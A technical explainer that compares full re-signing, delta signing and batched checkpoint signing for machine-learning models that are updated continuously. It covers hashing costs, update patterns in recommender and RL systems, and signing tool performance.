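# Re-signing continuously updated models: full re-signing, delta signing and batched checkpoint signing compared

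## What a model signature proves and why updates invalidate it

A model signature is a short piece of cryptographic data distributed with a machine-learning model. Anyone with a copy of the model can use the signature to check who released the model and whether any byte has changed since. Software publishers have signed programs this way for decades, and model publishers have begun to do the same. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guidance paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS.

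A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and some operators keep adjusting them after the model enters service. Each update changes the data, so the old signature no longer matches it. The operator must therefore choose between signing the whole model after every update, signing only the parameters that changed, and covering several updates with one signature.

### Digests and signatures

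A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a 140 GB model. Its digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its digest of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies SHA-256 in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). The standard calls such a function secure because nobody can feasibly find an input that matches a given digest, or two different inputs that share one. Cryptographers call the second property collision resistance. Collisions exist because there are far more possible files than 32-byte strings, but finding one by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, so in practice a digest can stand in for the file.

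SHA-256 cuts its input into 64-byte blocks and mixes them one after another into a running result. A 140 GB model has about 2.2 billion blocks. Changing an early block alters the running result at every later step, so the computer has to reprocess everything from that block onward.

A signature ties the digest to a person or organisation. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer holds a private key and a related public key that anyone may have. The private key must stay secret, because anyone who steals it can sign anything as the signer. To sign data, the signer hashes it and feeds the digest and the private key into the signature algorithm. The verifier hashes its own copy of the data and uses the public key to check the result against the signature. If a publisher signs "hello" and a recipient's copy reads "Hello", the check fails. The recipient can also show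 a valid signature to a third party as evidence that the signer produced it.

Hashing takes longer as a model grows, but the signature algorithm receives only a few dozen bytes whatever the model's size. Changing the signature algorithm therefore does not reduce the hashing. NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two standards, approved in August 2024, that aim to resist quantum computers. An operator who adopted either one would still have to hash 140 GB before signing.

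Suppose one parameter of that model has the value 1.0, stored in bfloat16, a common two-byte number format. The next larger value is 1.0078125, which differs by one bit, so an update that raises the parameter to that value flips one bit out of 1.12 trillion. The model's answers would very probably stay the same, but its digest would be completely different and the signature check would fail, just as it would if an attacker had flipped the bit.

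CoSAI concludes that a producer must create a new signature for every model it derives from an earlier one, whether by retraining, fine-tuning or quantization (storing the parameters at lower precision). The paper is written for model releases and leaves the exact timing of signing and checking to depend on each workflow's overhead and threats, but timing is most of the difficulty for a model that changes every few minutes.

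### Manifests, Merkle trees and transparency logs

A model usually consists of a few large parameter files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. CoSAI advises against signing each file separately, since the consumer then has to collect and check several signatures, and files from different versions can get mixed. The producer should instead sign a manifest, which lists the files and the digest of each. If someone swaps in last month's tokenizer, the check fails because its digest doesn't match the manifest, even though it is a genuine file from the same producer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works this way. Separate digests also let a computer hash files in parallel, and for extremely large models CoSAI suggests digests for portions of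 a file.

A Merkle tree arranges digests so that one of them commits to all the data. The computer hashes each piece of data, joins neighbouring digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single digest, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, illustrate the structure with seven pieces. A verifier who trusts the root and holds the fourth piece needs only three further digests to check that the piece belongs to the tree:

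- the digest of the third piece, which the verifier combines with the digest of the fourth;
- the digest that covers the first and second pieces, which completes the left half of the tree;
- the digest that covers the fifth to seventh pieces, which completes the root.

If the result equals the trusted root, the fourth piece is genuine. The list of extra digests is called an inclusion proof, and its length grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces. For a tree over a million pieces, the proof contains about 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The pieces can be parts of one model or successive versions of the whole model, and the strategies below use both.

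A transparency log is a public record that lets its operator add entries but lets nobody remove one unnoticed. The entries are the leaves of a growing Merkle tree, and the operator regularly signs the current root and the tree's size to produce a signed tree head. Someone who saw the tree at four entries and sees it again at seven needs one more digest, covering the three new entries, to confirm that the first four are still there and unchanged. According to Laurie and colleagues, such a consistency proof for a tree of n entries needs at most log2(n) + 1 digests, with the logarithm rounded up. A model that changes every 10 minutes would add 52,560 entries in a year, and a proof for a tree of that size would need at most 17 digests, or 544 bytes.

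Laurie and colleagues wrote the protocol for website certificates but note that it suits any binary data. They acknowledge that interested parties can discover a bad entry if they check the log, but that the log does not prevent one. A dishonest log operator can also show different versions of the log to different clients, so users have to trust the operator unless there are further safeguards.

### Who signs, who verifies and whom they distrust

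CoSAI distinguishes model producers, model consumers and the distributors between them, such as the model hub Hugging Face. The producer should sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between training and publication. The consumer should first decide whether it trusts the signer, then verify the signature as late as possible, ideally just before loading the model from disk into memory.

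Neither side needs to trust the storage, the network, the hub, or any machine that caches or relays the files between those two moments. CoSAI says signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model, which is fair as long as consumers check the signature. A hub can still withhold a new version or hand out an old one whose signature is valid.

With continuously updated models, the producer and the consumer will often be a training cluster and serving machines owned by the same company. A signature is still useful because the data crosses shared storage and networks. But a person can't approve 144 updates a day by hand, as they could a quarterly release, so an automated system needs constant access to the private key. Anyone who takes over that system can get valid signatures for any parameters they choose. The signature also doesn't protect against changes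 in a serving machine's memory after the signature is checked.

### Five guarantees

"Signed" can mean several things to the people who rely on it, and the strategies do not deliver all of them equally. Five separate guarantees serve as the yardstick:

1. *Integrity*: the bytes are unaltered since the signer signed them.
2. *Origin*: they come from the named signer, or strictly from someone with that signer's private key.
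3. *Completeness*: the loaded state is the entire state that the signer intended, with nothing missing and nothing mixed in from another version.
4. *Freshness*: the loaded state is the latest one.
5. *Auditability*: someone can check afterwards which states the signer issued, and in what order.

An ordinary signature provides integrity and origin, which is all that NIST claims for it. A single signature over a manifest of the whole model also provides completeness, but separate signatures over its pieces let an attacker combine pieces that the signer never released together. The Update Framework, a design for securing software updates, calls this a mix-and-match attack. It also lists the indefinite freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps serving files that the client has already seen so that the client never learns of newer ones. Every signature in a freeze attack is valid, and the only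 property missing is freshness. Auditability requires someone to keep the records, for instance in a transparency log.

None of the five is about the model's quality. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If an attacker slips poisoned examples into the training data and the operator signs the resulting model, the signature will still verify.

CoSAI allows a producer to attach signed claims to a model, such as its score on a benchmark. These claims are less useful for a continuously updated model, because each one refers to the digest of the state that the producer tested. After the next update, the running state has a different digest and no score. The operator must either repeat the test or assume that a small update did not matter, and a signature cannot justify that assumption.

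### Three strategies on a four-parameter model

An example model has four parameters, (5, 2, 7, 1), which its operator has hashed and signed as state 0. Three updates follow, each changing one parameter.

In full re-signing, the operator hashes the whole model after every update and signs the hash. Each state has its own signature, so a machine can check any state without data from earlier ones. But both the signer and the verifier must read all the parameters each time, including those that did not change.

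In delta signing, the operator signs only the delta, a record of the parameters that an update changes. Each delta applies to one exact model state, called its base. Signing and checking take little computation when few parameters change, but the signature covers only the delta, so the verifier has to apply it to the correct base to get the full state.

In batched checkpoint signing, one signature covers several updates. A checkpoint is a complete saved state of the parameters. The periodic form signs every k-th checkpoint and leaves those in between unsigned. The tree form hashes every checkpoint, builds a Merkle tree over the digests, and signs the root once for the whole batch. In both forms, a new state can be in use before any signature covers it, and the exposure window is how long this lasts.

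The table shows what the operator signs after each update, with k = 3 and a batch of three for the tree.

| Update | New state | Full re-signing | Delta signing | Batched, periodic form | Batched, tree form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 8, 1) | digest of state 1 | "base: state 0; third parameter becomes 8" | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | (4, 2, 8, 1) | digest of state 2 | "base: state 1; first parameter becomes 4" | nothing | nothing |
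| 3 | (4, 2, 8, 3) | digest of state 3 | "base: state 2; fourth parameter becomes 3" | digest of state 3 | root over the digests of states 1, 2 and 3 |

Suppose a serving machine misses the second update. Under full re-signing, it fetches state 3, checks one signature and is current. Catch-up is this work of fetching and verifying what a machine missed. Under delta signing, the machine needs the second and third deltas, in that order. If it applies only the third and ignores the base named in it, it ends up with (5, 2, 8, 3), a state the operator never produced. Every signature it checked was valid, but those signatures prove only the integrity and origin of each delta, not the completeness of the resulting state.

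In the periodic form, states 1 and 2 are never signed, so nobody can later use a signature to verify what the machines were running after the first update. The tree form covers both states once the third arrives, but it requires hashing every state.

### The example deployment

Hashing four parameters takes negligible time, so the comparison uses an invented deployment of realistic size: a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each (140 GB), an update every 10 minutes that changes 1% of the parameters, and 100 serving machines. It assumes that each machine hashes 2 GB per second, which is an illustrative rate, not a measured one. No published benchmark appears to compare the three strategies on the same model, so a comparison has to combine measurements of the separate components with arithmetic that readers can redo.

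At the assumed rate, hashing the whole model takes 70 seconds of each 10-minute update interval. Hashing the new values from one update (700 million parameters, or 1.4 GB) takes 0.7 seconds, excluding the data that records which parameters they replace. The signer does this work once per update, but every machine that verifies for itself repeats it. If all 100 machines hash the whole model, each update takes 7,000 machine-seconds, or nearly two machine-hours. Faster hardware would shorten both hashing times, but hashing everything would still take 100 times as long as hashing the changed values, because each update changes 1% of the parameters.

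## How often deployed models change and how much of them changes

The example deployment assumes an update every 10 minutes that changes 1% of the parameters. In real systems, the time between updates ranges from seconds to hours, and one update can change a fraction of a percent of the parameters or nearly all of them.

The interval between updates limits the time available for signing and checking. Hashing the example model takes 70 seconds, which is 0.4% of a five-hour interval but too long to keep up with an update every minute. A delta's size relative to the whole model depends on the share of parameters that changed and on their location. The delta has to record where each new value belongs, and the positions of a million neighbouring parameters take much less space to record than those of a million scattered ones.

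### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or adverts each user sees. Most of its parameters are in embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for every user, video or other item. Training changes only the rows for users and items that appear in the latest data. The remaining parameters, called dense because every training example involves all of them, form an ordinary neural network.

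*Check-N-Run* (2020) describes a Meta system that saved incremental checkpoints, which record changes rather than the complete state, and stored them at reduced precision to shrink them further. According to *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022), new parameters still took minutes to hours to reach users in Check-N-Run and a comparable NVIDIA system.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, cut the interval between updates to about a minute. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes production models of several terabytes. The training machines keep a list of the embedding rows they have updated since the last transfer and send only those rows to the serving machines. They send the dense parameters once a day, when traffic is low. In the paper's hypothetical example, 100,000 rows of 4 KB each change in a minute, which makes a delta of about 400 MB. For a 4 TB model, that would be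 0.01% of the data.

Under this schedule, the serving machines combine fresh rows with a dense network that can be a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss of quality from the mismatch, but it complicates signing because the combined parameters usually don't match any state the training machines ever held. A signed digest of the trainer's parameters would fail verification on every serving machine, so the operator would have to sign the combination it intends to serve.

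Tencent's Ekko works on an even shorter timescale. In 2022 it held 40 TB of parameters across hundreds of models, and a change reached all six of its data centres in 2.4 seconds on average. Across these services, 3.08% of the parameters changed per hour. Sima and colleagues also measured one unusually busy model, in which 4.3% of the parameters changed in 10 minutes but only about 10% in an hour. If each 10-minute interval had changed different parameters, the hourly figure would have been about 26%. It was lower because popular items and active users are updated repeatedly, so one hourly delta would be less than half the size of six 10-minute deltas together.

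Ekko's servers fetch changes from one another at their own pace, so two copies of a model can differ briefly. Sima and colleagues accept this because slightly different parameters give nearly the same recommendations. But any difference in parameters changes the model's digest, so a whole-model check would fail on any server that was a few changes behind. The operator would have to sign individual changes or regularly define a state that every server should reach. The volume of changes is also a problem, because Ekko can apply a billion of them (212 GB) per second, and hashing alone would occupy 106 machines at 2 GB/s each.

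Operators accept this trouble because fresh parameters earn money, though the gain depends on the service. Liu and colleagues simulated different update intervals on a public dataset of advert clicks and scored the predictions by AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which random guessing gets 50. Updating every hour instead of every five hours raised the score from 79.66 to 79.78, and updating every half hour added only another 0.02. Delay seems to matter more for short videos. When Sima and colleagues compared a model trained on current data with one whose data arrived 20 minutes late, the current model recommended a 3.82% higher share of newly posted videos, and its users spent 1.68% more time browsing. An operator who wants longer intervals to save on signing would have to weigh the savings against such losses.

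Neither the Monolith paper nor the Ekko paper describes a cryptographic check on the parameters. Ekko monitors the quality of its recommendations and restores an earlier state if they get worse. In a test, undoing one minute of changes took 6.4 seconds. Unlike a signature, this monitoring can also catch the effects of bad training data, but an attacker who altered a few rows without changing the overall quality figures would probably go unnoticed.

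Minute-by-minute updates did not become universal after 2022. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, identifies model size as one of the main obstacles to faster and more frequent updates. An account published by the engineering conference @Scale (2025) describes a system whose updates took three to six hours before engineers began working to shorten the delay.

### Language models retrained on live use

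Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Composer language model by reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that makes highly rated outputs more likely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) reports that the company releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into ratings, and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the checkpoint and deploys it if the results show no significant regression.

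Jackson and colleagues don't give the model's size or mention a cryptographic check on its parameters. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2.5 at about 1 TB. Hashing 1 TB would take a little over eight minutes at the illustrative rate, or less than 3% of a five-hour cycle, so full re-signing looks practical here. The long interval also leaves time to test every checkpoint before release, so Cursor could attach a fresh signed test result to each one.

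Models are updated at much shorter intervals during RL training. The trainer adjusts the parameters while separate inference machines use the current model to produce the answers used for training. If the inference machines fall too far behind, training can become unstable, so the trainer has to keep sending them new parameters. These machines don't serve the public, but like a fleet that does, they must replace a large model's parameters quickly, using data from another machine.

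In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report a live run of this kind over the public internet. They trained a 14 GB model with seven billion parameters and published a delta about every six minutes, after up to eight training steps. The deltas averaged 108 MB, about 1/130 of the model's size. The inference machines belonged to anonymous volunteers and fetched the data from shared storage, so nobody could assume its integrity. The system includes a signed manifest, and each delta comes with a digest of the complete parameters that should result from applying it. Every reconstruction in the experiments passed its check.

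Several other groups have built systems that send only the changed values. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), which describes one of them, notes that the whole process can still take a lot of work even when the delta is small. Miahi and Belilovsky's trainer, for example, finds the changes by comparing the new state with a complete stored copy of the previous one. For a 140 GB model, that means reading 280 GB before there is a delta to sign. AReaL-DTE avoids the stored copy by reconstructing the old values, and it looks for changes while converting the parameters for inference.

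### Why most stored values survive a training step

RL training changes most of a model's parameters. Hu and colleagues compared successive states of a 30-billion-parameter model under five variants of RL. In the trainer's copy, which uses four bytes per parameter, more than 99% of the values changed between one transfer and the next. Only 0.60% to 0.70% of the values changed in the two-byte bfloat16 copy that the inference machines use, because most of the changes were lost in rounding.

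Near 0.01, bfloat16 values are about 0.000061 apart. Suppose a parameter starts at one of these values, 0.0100098, and each training step raises it by 0.000003, a typical step at the learning rate (the setting that scales step size) in Miahi and Belilovsky's main measurements.

| Training steps | Trainer's four-byte copy | Bfloat16 copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100098 | 0.0100098 |
| 1 | 0.0100128 | 0.0100098 |
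| 10 | 0.0100398 | 0.0100098 |
| 11 | 0.0100428 | 0.0100708 |

The bfloat16 value stays the same until the trainer's copy passes 0.0100403, halfway to the next available value. The trainer's copy accumulates the small steps in the meantime. Miahi and Belilovsky use a rule of thumb instead of the exact spacing and arrive at about 13 steps. Real parameters often take longer because successive steps can cancel out. Larger bfloat16 values are also further apart, so a parameter at 1.0 would need about 1,300 steps before its bfloat16 value changed to 1.0078125.

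The share of changed values therefore depends on the number format. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, it was 0.61% in bfloat16, 2.43% in float16 (a two-byte format with finer spacing) and 0.07% in a one-byte format. Cursor says it adjusts all of Composer's weights, but the delta could still be small because the number format affects how many stored values change. The company has not published the share that changes in the served copy.

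A signer can take advantage of the small deltas if the copy in service counts as the model. A checkpoint for resuming training has to include the four-byte values, and nearly all of those change every time.

### Four kinds of update

*Dense updates* change nearly every stored value. They are likely when the learning rate is high, and Miahi and Belilovsky note that initial training uses rates 100 to 1,000 times higher than RL fine-tuning. At 100 times the rate in the example above, each step would move the parameter by 0.0003, about five bfloat16 spacings, so its stored value would change every time. A delta would then be as large as the model, and signing only the delta would save almost nothing.

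*Scattered updates* change a small share of the values, but in almost every part of the model. This is the typical pattern for RL with bfloat16 parameters. Hu and colleagues found that only 5% to 6% of tensors, the arrays that store a model's parameters, had no changed values. Even among expert tensors, which belong to sub-networks that each process only some of the input, 98% changed in every one of 10 consecutive transfers. An operator therefore can't save much by skipping unchanged tensors, and the scattering also limits what tree hashing can save.

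The share of values that change, scattered across the model, varies with the model and the training method. Hu and colleagues measured less than 0.5% for most of the training of a 671-billion-parameter model, but between 1% and 2% for a 106-billion-parameter model. Miahi and Belilovsky also tested a set-up in which four trainers worked separately for several steps before merging their results. In that set-up, 4.3% to 6.1% of the values changed between merged states.

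The total number of changed values grows slowly with the number of steps, as it does in Ekko. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 1% of the values differed after one step, less than 2% after eight steps and less than 3% after 32. This is partly because many of the same positions change repeatedly. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth transfer, around three quarters of the changing positions had already changed in an earlier one. Publishing only every eighth step therefore takes much less data than publishing every step, but the serving machines use older parameters.

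*Confined updates* change whole blocks and leave the rest unchanged. Examples are updates to Monolith's embedding rows and to a language model in which the operator trains only the last few layers. The delta for such an update needs little position data. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, each row has 1,024 numbers, so one row identifier locates 1,024 new values, whereas scattered changes need a position for each value.

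*Adapter updates* leave the original parameters frozen and train a small add-on. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the add-on to a large matrix is the product of two thin ones. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million parameters. A typical adapter for it, made of an 8,192 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 8,192 matrix, has 262,144 parameters, or 0.4% as many. The signature on the frozen model remains valid even if the adapter changes completely at every update. The operator signs the new adapter and states which frozen model it belongs to, as with a delta and its base.

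This advantage disappears if the operator merges the adapter into the model to speed up inference. The product of the two thin matrices is the same size as the large one, so merging adds a value to each of the 67 million parameters. Rounding may erase the smallest additions, but the update is still scattered or dense.

The 1% in the example deployment is close to the measurements for RL in bfloat16. The example represents a language model updated every 10 minutes, which is much more often than Cursor's five-hour interval for Composer and closer to the interval in Miahi and Belilovsky's training run. The table compares the example with the systems whose operators or developers have published the most detail.

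| System and source | Update interval | Model size | Size of the change | Pattern | Integrity check described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Monolith, Liu and colleagues | about a minute for embedding rows, a day for dense parameters | several TB | 400 MB a minute (illustration) | confined to embedding rows | none |
| Tencent's Ekko, Sima and colleagues | continuous, 2.4 seconds to reach all data centres | 40 TB across hundreds of models | 3.08% of parameters an hour (measured) | mostly confined to active users and items | no cryptographic check; restores an earlier state if quality falls |
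| Cursor's Composer, Jackson and colleagues | five hours at the fastest (company's claim) | not given | not given | not given | no cryptographic check; tests before release |
| Live RL training run, Miahi and Belilovsky | about six minutes | 14 GB | 108 MB (measured) | scattered | signed manifest and a digest of the resulting parameters |
| SparseRL-Sync, Hu and colleagues | every transfer during RL training | 8 to 671 billion parameters | 0.60% to 0.70% of values in the 30-billion-parameter model (measured) | scattered | bit-exact match with full transfers in a 500-step test |
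| Example deployment | 10 minutes (assumed) | 140 GB | 1% of parameters, or 1.4 GB of new values (assumed) | scattered, as in RL | depends on the strategy |

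## Signing the whole model at every update

Full re-signing treats every update as a new release. Developers built today's model-signing software for releases, so this strategy needs little new code. The software also handles models nearly as large as the example model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a signed 131.43 GB version of Llama 3.1 in the company's catalogue. But NVIDIA signs each version once, just before publishing it, while the example operator would have to sign 144 times a day.

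### From files to a signed bundle

The format that Maruseac and colleagues describe, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), comes with a free tool. Its developers belong to Sigstore, an open-source project that lets people sign software without looking after long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), signing works as follows:

1. The tool lists the files in the model's folder, leaving out version-control data such as the .git folder.
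2. It hashes each file. It can also divide large files into pieces, called shards, and hash each shard separately.
3. It collects the names and digests in a manifest.
4. It puts the manifest into a standard form of statement about software, called an in-toto statement, and signs that statement.
5. It writes the statement, the signature and the material needed to check them to a separate file, the bundle. The model's own files stay as they were.

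To verify the model, the tool checks the signature in the bundle, then hashes the local files again and compares the resulting manifest with the signed one. Every verifier therefore repeats all the hashing in step 2.

Shards let several processors work on one file. The tool originally made shards of about 1 MB. In *change default shard size to 1GB*, the developer spencerschrock (2025) reported that larger shards sped up the work by 5% to 87%, depending on the model, and shrank the manifest by 99.9%. The example model would need 140,000 digests with 1 MB shards (4.5 MB at 32 bytes each), but only 140 with 1 GB shards (4.5 KB). However, with 1 GB shards, changing a single parameter forces the signer to hash a whole gigabyte again, which matters for schemes that reuse old digests.

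The tool can hash with SHA-256 or the newer BLAKE2 and BLAKE3. The verifier must use the same hash function and shard size as the signer. The tool has detected these settings automatically since version 0.3.1, according to Sigstore's *Releases*, so an operator can change them between updates without reconfiguring 100 machines.

The operator must also choose a kind of key. The simplest is a key pair stored in two files. A certificate also names the key's owner and an authority that vouches for it. The tool can also use an interface called PKCS #11 to work with hardware devices that sign without releasing the private key. Such a device suits an automated signer, because an intruder who takes over the signing machine can request signatures but can't copy the key.

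Sigstore's default method needs no stored key. The training job proves its identity, for instance as a Google Cloud account, and receives a certificate. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, and a transparency log records each signature. The example operator would need 144 certificates and 144 log entries a day, and each update would depend on an outside service. Anyone reading the public log could also work out the update schedule, though an operator can run a private instance instead.

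### Where the time goes

A signing tool can read one chunk of a file while it hashes another. The slower of the two activities then determines how long the whole job takes:

time = model size ÷ the slower of the read rate and the hash rate

At the illustrative 2 GB/s, the example model takes 70 seconds to hash at the signer and another 70 at each serving machine. A new state therefore enters service at least 140 seconds after training produced it, not counting the transfer, which is almost a quarter of the 10-minute interval. If the storage delivers only 1 GB/s, each pass takes 140 seconds and a faster hash function makes no difference.

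The signature itself adds almost no time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured 8.94 milliseconds to sign a record containing one model digest, about 1/7,800 of the 70 seconds.

The tool's developers published timings of an early version in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*. Signing an 8 KB model took about a second, almost all of which must be fixed overhead, such as starting the program and contacting Sigstore's services. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing a 14 GB model took 12.2 seconds without parallel shards and 2.1 seconds with them. On a machine with two virtual processors, it took about two minutes with or without shards. Verification took roughly as long as signing.

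A second estimate comes from eBASH, a project that measures the speed of hash functions. It lists 2.05 processor cycles per byte for SHA-256 and 0.93 for BLAKE3 on one core of a recent Intel chip. At an assumed four billion cycles per second, that core would hash 1.95 GB/s with SHA-256 and 4.3 GB/s with BLAKE3. The illustrative 2 GB/s is therefore about the speed of SHA-256 on one good core.

The table gives times for the example model, all calculated from these measurements. The rates for the signing tool exclude its fixed overhead.

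| Set-up | Source of the measurement | Rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rate | none (assumed) | 2 GB/s | 70 seconds |
| One core, SHA-256 | eBASH | 1.95 GB/s | 72 seconds |
| One core, BLAKE3 | eBASH | 4.3 GB/s | 33 seconds |
| 48 virtual processors, no parallel shards | Sigstore | 1.2 GB/s | 1.9 minutes |
| 48 virtual processors, parallel 1 GB shards | Sigstore | 12.7 GB/s | 11 seconds |
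| Two virtual processors | Sigstore | 0.11 GB/s | 20 minutes |

The small machine in the last row can't re-sign the whole model at every update, because signing takes 20 minutes and updates arrive every 10. It had only 4 GB of memory, so it had to read the 14 GB model from disk. The disk was probably the bottleneck, since parallel hashing didn't help.

The 11-second estimate could be too low. Sigstore's developers ran each test only once. Few disks deliver 12.7 GB/s, and the larger machine had 200 GB of memory, so the operating system may have kept the freshly downloaded model there. The estimate could also be too high, because the 14 GB test model had only about 14 shards, which left most of the 48 processors idle. The example model has 140 shards and could use all of them if the storage kept up.

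The choice of hash function can matter as much as the number of processors. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a processor, depending on the function. The model is about 6.4 GB at four bytes per parameter, but the paper lists it at 8.6 GB, so the slowest function processed between 0.25 and 0.33 GB/s. Hashing the example model at that speed would take seven to nine and a half minutes, nearly the whole interval.

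### Reading the model twice

The signing tool reads the model's files to hash them but doesn't load the model, so the serving software has to read the same files again to put the parameters into memory. At 2 GB/s, each pass takes a serving machine 70 seconds, or 140 seconds for both. If the machine has well over 140 GB of spare memory, the operating system may keep the data from the first pass and make the second much faster.

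The signer has a similar problem, because training software usually writes a checkpoint to storage and a separate program then reads it back to hash it. Gan and Ghodsi found that saving GPT2-XL took 34 seconds and hashing added as much as 26 seconds more.

The trainer and the serving machine can both avoid the extra pass by hashing the data as they write or receive it. Sigstore's developers have proposed building signing into the command that saves a model, although such a command can still read the files back unless it is written to hash them during the save. On a serving machine, the loader can check the manifest's signature first and then compare each 1 GB shard with its digest as the shard arrives. If a shard doesn't match, the loader stops and discards what it has received.

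The machine must not use any of the parameters until the last shard passes verification. This rule is easy to follow with file formats that contain only numbers. However, an older format from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, can run code stored in the file during loading unless the operator restricts it. The machine has to verify such a file completely before opening it, so it must read the file twice, once to verify it and once to load it.

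Reading the files twice also leaves time for someone to change them between the check and the load, a weakness covered in the discussion of attacks.

### Hashing on the GPU

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of small processing units and very fast memory. If the GPU hashes the parameters after they arrive in its memory, the machine needs to read the files only once. It can also load them directly from storage to the GPU, which it couldn't do if the main processor did the hashing.

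SHA-256 processes its blocks in order, so a GPU can't split a single long SHA-256 computation among thousands of units. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry instead uses a Merkle tree, in which each GPU thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes. A 140 GB model would have about 17 million of these blocks.

GPU software scatters a model's layers across memory, and Gan and Ghodsi compared three ways to hash them. Copying the layers into one continuous block first is simple but needs as much free memory as the model takes up, which few operators could spare for a 140 GB model. Hashing each layer separately avoids the copy but is usually slower. The fastest method in most tests leaves the layers in place and gives the GPU threads a table of the layers' addresses. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

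With this method, Sentry hashed models between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, another standard hash function. If SHA-3 was also the function that took 26 seconds on the main processor, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds, or 11 to 15 milliseconds per gigabyte. At that rate, hashing the example model would take around two seconds, with the model spread over several GPUs because it is too large for one.

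The gains were smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. They reached 30 times on the workstation GPU used for most of the tests and 52 times on a data-centre GPU. These figures somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because Gan and Ghodsi's baseline hashed the model sequentially on a 64-core machine. Hashing shards in parallel made Sigstore's tool about 10 times as fast in its developers' test, so a GPU might be only a few times as fast as a CPU that hashes SHA-256 in parallel. The timings cover only hashing, so an operator still has to add the time to move 140 GB into GPU memory.

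Sentry also can't be used to check an ordinary OMS signature. Sigstore's tool signs digests of files or shards, while Sentry computes the root of a tree over the parameters in memory, so the two values differ even when the parameters are identical. The signer would have to publish the tree root too, and sign the tokenizer and configuration files separately because they never reach the GPU as parameters. An operator who controls both the trainer and the serving machines could do this fairly easily.

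Spoczynski and Melara (2025), of Intel Labs, make much larger claims for GPU hashing in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They state that verifying a 100 GB model with SHA-256 can take several minutes on a CPU and that their method reduces this to seconds. The paper contains no timings to support the claim. Its "Performance Results" section is empty, and a later section on "empirical scaling results" describes trends without giving times or comparing hardware.

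Their figures for the main processor also disagree. They estimate that verifying 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another, would take 50 to 100 hours. That is 500,000 GB in 180,000 to 360,000 seconds, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s. At those rates, a 100 GB model takes 36 to 72 seconds, not several minutes. The shorter estimate is more believable because the range of 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s includes both the illustrative 2 GB/s and the single-core SHA-256 rate.

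The claimed GPU speed is harder to accept. Spoczynski and Melara claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is at least 11 times as fast as the best rate implied by Gan and Ghodsi's measurements. By their own figures, the connection between the main processor and the GPU carries 32 GB/s, so moving a gigabyte across it takes 31 milliseconds. The claim could only apply to data already in GPU memory, and even there the fastest GPUs they mention would need a third of a millisecond just to read each gigabyte.

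The published code doesn't avoid reading the file twice either. It reads the file to hash it and then has PyTorch load it again from storage, so the file could change between the check and its use, which the design is supposed to prevent. The code also marks the model as verified before comparing the hash with anything, and checks signatures only if the caller supplies keys. The listing shows only selected methods, so the full program may be stricter. GPU hashing is still a sound idea, but the evidence for it comes from Gan and Ghodsi, whose largest model had 1.6 billion parameters.

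### What the signature establishes

A signature over the whole manifest provides integrity, origin and completeness, regardless of which version the machine ran before. Catching up takes the same work after any absence. A machine that has been off for a day has missed 144 updates, but it fetches one model and hashes it for 70 seconds, as it would after missing a single update.

The signature also doesn't depend on how the parameters reached the machine. A machine that already has the previous state could receive only the changed values, rebuild the files and hash the result. Any mistake in rebuilding them would produce a wrong digest. Full re-signing therefore doesn't require sending 140 GB to every machine every 10 minutes, although each machine still has to hash 140 GB.

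If the serving machines wait for verification before switching to a new state, the exposure window is zero. They keep running the previous signed state until then, so users get the new one a little later. Auditability depends on the kind of key. Sigstore's default method records every signature in a log, whereas operators who sign with an ordinary key must keep their own records.

Like any ordinary signature, a signature on the whole model doesn't show whether that state is the latest. After a year, an attacker who controls the storage can choose among 52,560 validly signed states, including any that the operator withdrew because they gave dangerous answers. The operator can put a small file with a serial number in the model's folder, where the manifest covers it, and have machines reject any number lower than the last one they accepted. This prevents a machine from returning to an older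 state, but the machine still can't detect whether a newer one exists.

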